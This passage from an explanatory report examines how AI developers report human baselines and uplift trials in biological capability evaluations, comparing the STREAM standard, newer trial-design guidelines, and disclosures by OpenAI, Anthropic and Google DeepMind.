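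STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer who gave two tired students ten minutes for a hard test could get full marks on all three criteria by describing this accurately.

### Rules for trials

STREAM's criteria do not cover uplift trials, but an appendix gives preliminary advice based on interviews with people who have run them. It advises researchers to disclose how they chose the task, whom they meant the participants to represent, and the smallest effect the trial could detect. It also advises them to report participants' experience with AI, any training they received, and whether the model's safeguards were on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already recommended reporting participants' expertise in biology and their experience with the AI system in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025).

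Some of the advice comes from practical problems. A company that tests its own employees may get participants who are more technically skilled than most attackers and who help each other. If only the group with AI receives training, the trainers may accidentally teach that group some biology too. Many interviewees also considered written plans a highly dubious substitute for a real attack. That concern applies to Anthropic's protocol trial, no matter how well the company reports the trial.

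*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, covers the design of trials as well as their reporting. Its 33 guidelines adapt practices from medicine, psychology and other fields. Researchers must define the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before collecting data. This means specifying the population, treatment, comparison and outcome, and deciding whether to measure the effect of being offered AI or of using it. These two effects can differ a lot when some people barely use the model.

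Researchers also need to justify the control condition. People without AI might have no tool, an older tool or whatever they normally use, and the choice changes what the study measures. The two groups' software should otherwise be the same, so that the effect of a better screen layout isn't mistaken for an effect of AI.

Researchers should also register their plan publicly in advance, with a single primary outcome, and report any departures from it. This could have prevented much of the argument over which result of OpenAI's 2024 trial should count.

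For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines recommend using a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 and planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. A trial would then need about 170 to 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 12 people in one group and six in the other, as in Anthropic's protocol trial, the effect would have to be about two standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. The required group sizes and the two-standard-deviation figure are this reference's own calculations. Nobody has yet piloted the framework or shown that following it improves research, as its authors acknowledge.

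They also avoid "uplift" as their main term because it presupposes that AI helps, when AI may make no difference or make people perform worse. Researchers who expect improvement may design and report their studies accordingly. The word also leaves unclear what a study compared. They prefer "treatment effect", which has no built-in direction, and provide a template for stating results. The template's wording is clumsy, but it makes a result hard to mistake for a finding about AI and biology in general. For the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, it would produce something like this: among 153 novices, assignment to AI access multiplied the rate of finishing the core tasks by an estimated 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with internet access alone, over eight weeks.

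### Two documents under the same criteria

The table applies STREAM's baseline criteria to the 2014 ImageNet paper, in which two people labeled photographs, and to Anthropic's account of the Mythos Preview protocol trial, in which biologists wrote laboratory plans. STREAM was not written for either kind of study, so the table adapts its criteria, treating the trial's control arm as the human baseline. The grades are this report's own, based on the details of each study given in earlier sections. "Missing" means those details don't address the criterion.

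| Item | ImageNet paper (2014) | Mythos Preview protocol trial (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Met: two annotators | Met: six with only the internet, 12 with the model |
| Qualifications | Met: "expert annotators" who had practiced on 500 and 100 images | Met: PhDs in biology, no background in weapons or defense |
| Recruitment | Missing | Missing |
| Scores | Met: errors of 5.1% and 12.0% | Partly met: control arm significantly worse than the group with the model, which averaged 4.3 critical failures |
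| Uncertainty | Partly met: p = 0.022 for the first annotator's lead, no interval for either person's error | Partly met: a significant difference, no interval |
| Differences between the tests | Met: people labeled a sample, and the paper gives GoogLeNet's error on the same images | Met: the control arm lacked the model |
| Time | Partly met: about one image a minute, no stated limit | Met: 16 hours |
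| Tools | Met: a searchable list with 13 example photographs per category | Met: the internet |
| Incentives | Missing | Missing |

The 2014 paper does fairly well for being 11 years older than the standard. Its most important gap is recruitment, since Karpathy took the test himself after his colleagues had done much worse. He explained this in his blog post, but a blog post would not count under STREAM's rule.

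The control arm's average matters most for the Anthropic trial. Without it, readers can't fill in the effect size in the 2026 template, so they know that the model helped but not by how much. Because there were only six people, Anthropic could list their individual scores.

STREAM's scoring does not reflect how much each gap matters, because a document gets no credit for a criterion unless it includes every minimum item. The ImageNet paper would get no credit for testing conditions because it does not state how much time the annotators were allowed, although one sentence would fix this. The Anthropic trial would get no credit for scores unless the control average appears somewhere, perhaps in a chart. Both omissions would lose all credit for a criterion, even though only a missing control average would leave readers without the comparison.

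### What developers disclose

The best evidence on developers' reporting comes from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who also helped to write STREAM. They graded the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers graded separately before all three discussed the results. They also invited the companies to object.

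At least one developer had at least partly met 16 of the 23 summarized criteria, so most of what STREAM requires is feasible. But OpenAI's best-reported test at least partly met only 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's five of 19. None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specific results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

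Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and found a modest gain over the previous version. The result was much more striking when Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the chart. The model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

But their own comparison had a problem, which they disclosed in the caption. On the virology test, the experts had to select every correct answer, while the model only had to pick one. This mismatch makes the model look better against the experts than it is. OpenAI had reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the easier format, but SecureBio measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1 on the harder one.

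All three reports came out before STREAM, so these grades are a starting point and not a measure of compliance. They are probably better than average, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed a lot. No one appears to have published a similar assessment of later reports. In September 2026, OpenAI gave the number of participants for three of the four biology baselines in its GPT-6 Astra system card, which is part of what STREAM requires. This doesn't show that STREAM changed OpenAI's reporting, because the o3 report had already included a human baseline for the virology test.

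### Secrecy, cost and time

Developers have a good reason to withhold some details of a biological test, because an attacker could learn from a full description which steps are hardest. But almost nothing in the baseline criteria carries this risk. An attacker learns little from knowing that six biologists worked for 16 hours, or what they earned. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI describes the methods and results of many evaluations as very opaque, and doubts that fear of helping attackers fully explains this.

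Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, make a related distinction between publishing a test's questions and publishing its procedures. In their model, a benchmark's validity *B* changes from one period to the next according to

*B*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)*B*ₜ + *A*

Here δ is the share of validity lost and *A* is what new work adds. Publishing the questions raises δ because developers can train on them, while publishing the procedures raises *A* because outsiders can hold the test's makers to account. Both effects are plausible, but they are assumptions of the model, so the model clarifies the argument without proving it. Details about baseline participants are clearly procedures.

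When a detail is dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that companies redact sensitive material that isn't central to the results and restrict who sees the riskiest reports. A secret plan can still be registered in advance by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the document, as *Evaluation Cards* (2026) mentions. An auditor who later receives the plan can recompute the code to confirm that nobody has changed the text.

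The value of such a statement depends on what the outside body saw and whether it can disagree in public. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when disclosure is appropriate, so that the developer can't present SecureBio's findings out of context. An approving sentence that the developer selected would be much weaker evidence.

The time and money required are a more serious objection to the 2026 guidelines than to STREAM. In *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics rated what kept them from doing studies with people. Lack of time came first, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by funding at 2.3. One interviewee had given up on a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. A trial with several hundred biologists could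 cost far more than either, whereas describing the six who have already taken part would take perhaps an hour.

A tight release schedule also doesn't prevent a developer from describing an existing baseline well. A developer may have only days between the last test and the launch, too little time to recruit and test a new group. But the virologists' scores have been available since 2025, and a developer could copy one good paragraph about them into every system card. STREAM also requires developers to state how long their safety teams had to consider the results before release, so readers could at least see if the assessment was rushed.

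### Full marks for a poor comparison

A detailed description can make a weak baseline look scientific. Bo and colleagues use "human-washing" for research that includes people superficially in order to appear valid. A developer could report the recruitment, pay and working hours of six biologists in full, but the sample would still be too small to support many conclusions about biologists in general.

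McCaslin and colleagues accept that a flawed test can meet their standard, but they argue that outsiders can find the flaws only if they have the details. The Gemini chart supports their point. Its caption mentions the format mismatch, so readers can discount the comparison. But anyone who copies the chart without the caption will spread the misleading version. ImageNet's 5.1% lost its context in much the same way.

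A total score would make this worse, because readers could easily take "25 out of 28" as a grade for the test, or even for the model's safety. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. The 2026 guidelines are a better check on quality because they also cover the choice of control group, the outcome and the number of participants. A developer that can't afford a trial of that size can still follow the guidelines' advice on wording and limit its claim to the people it tested.
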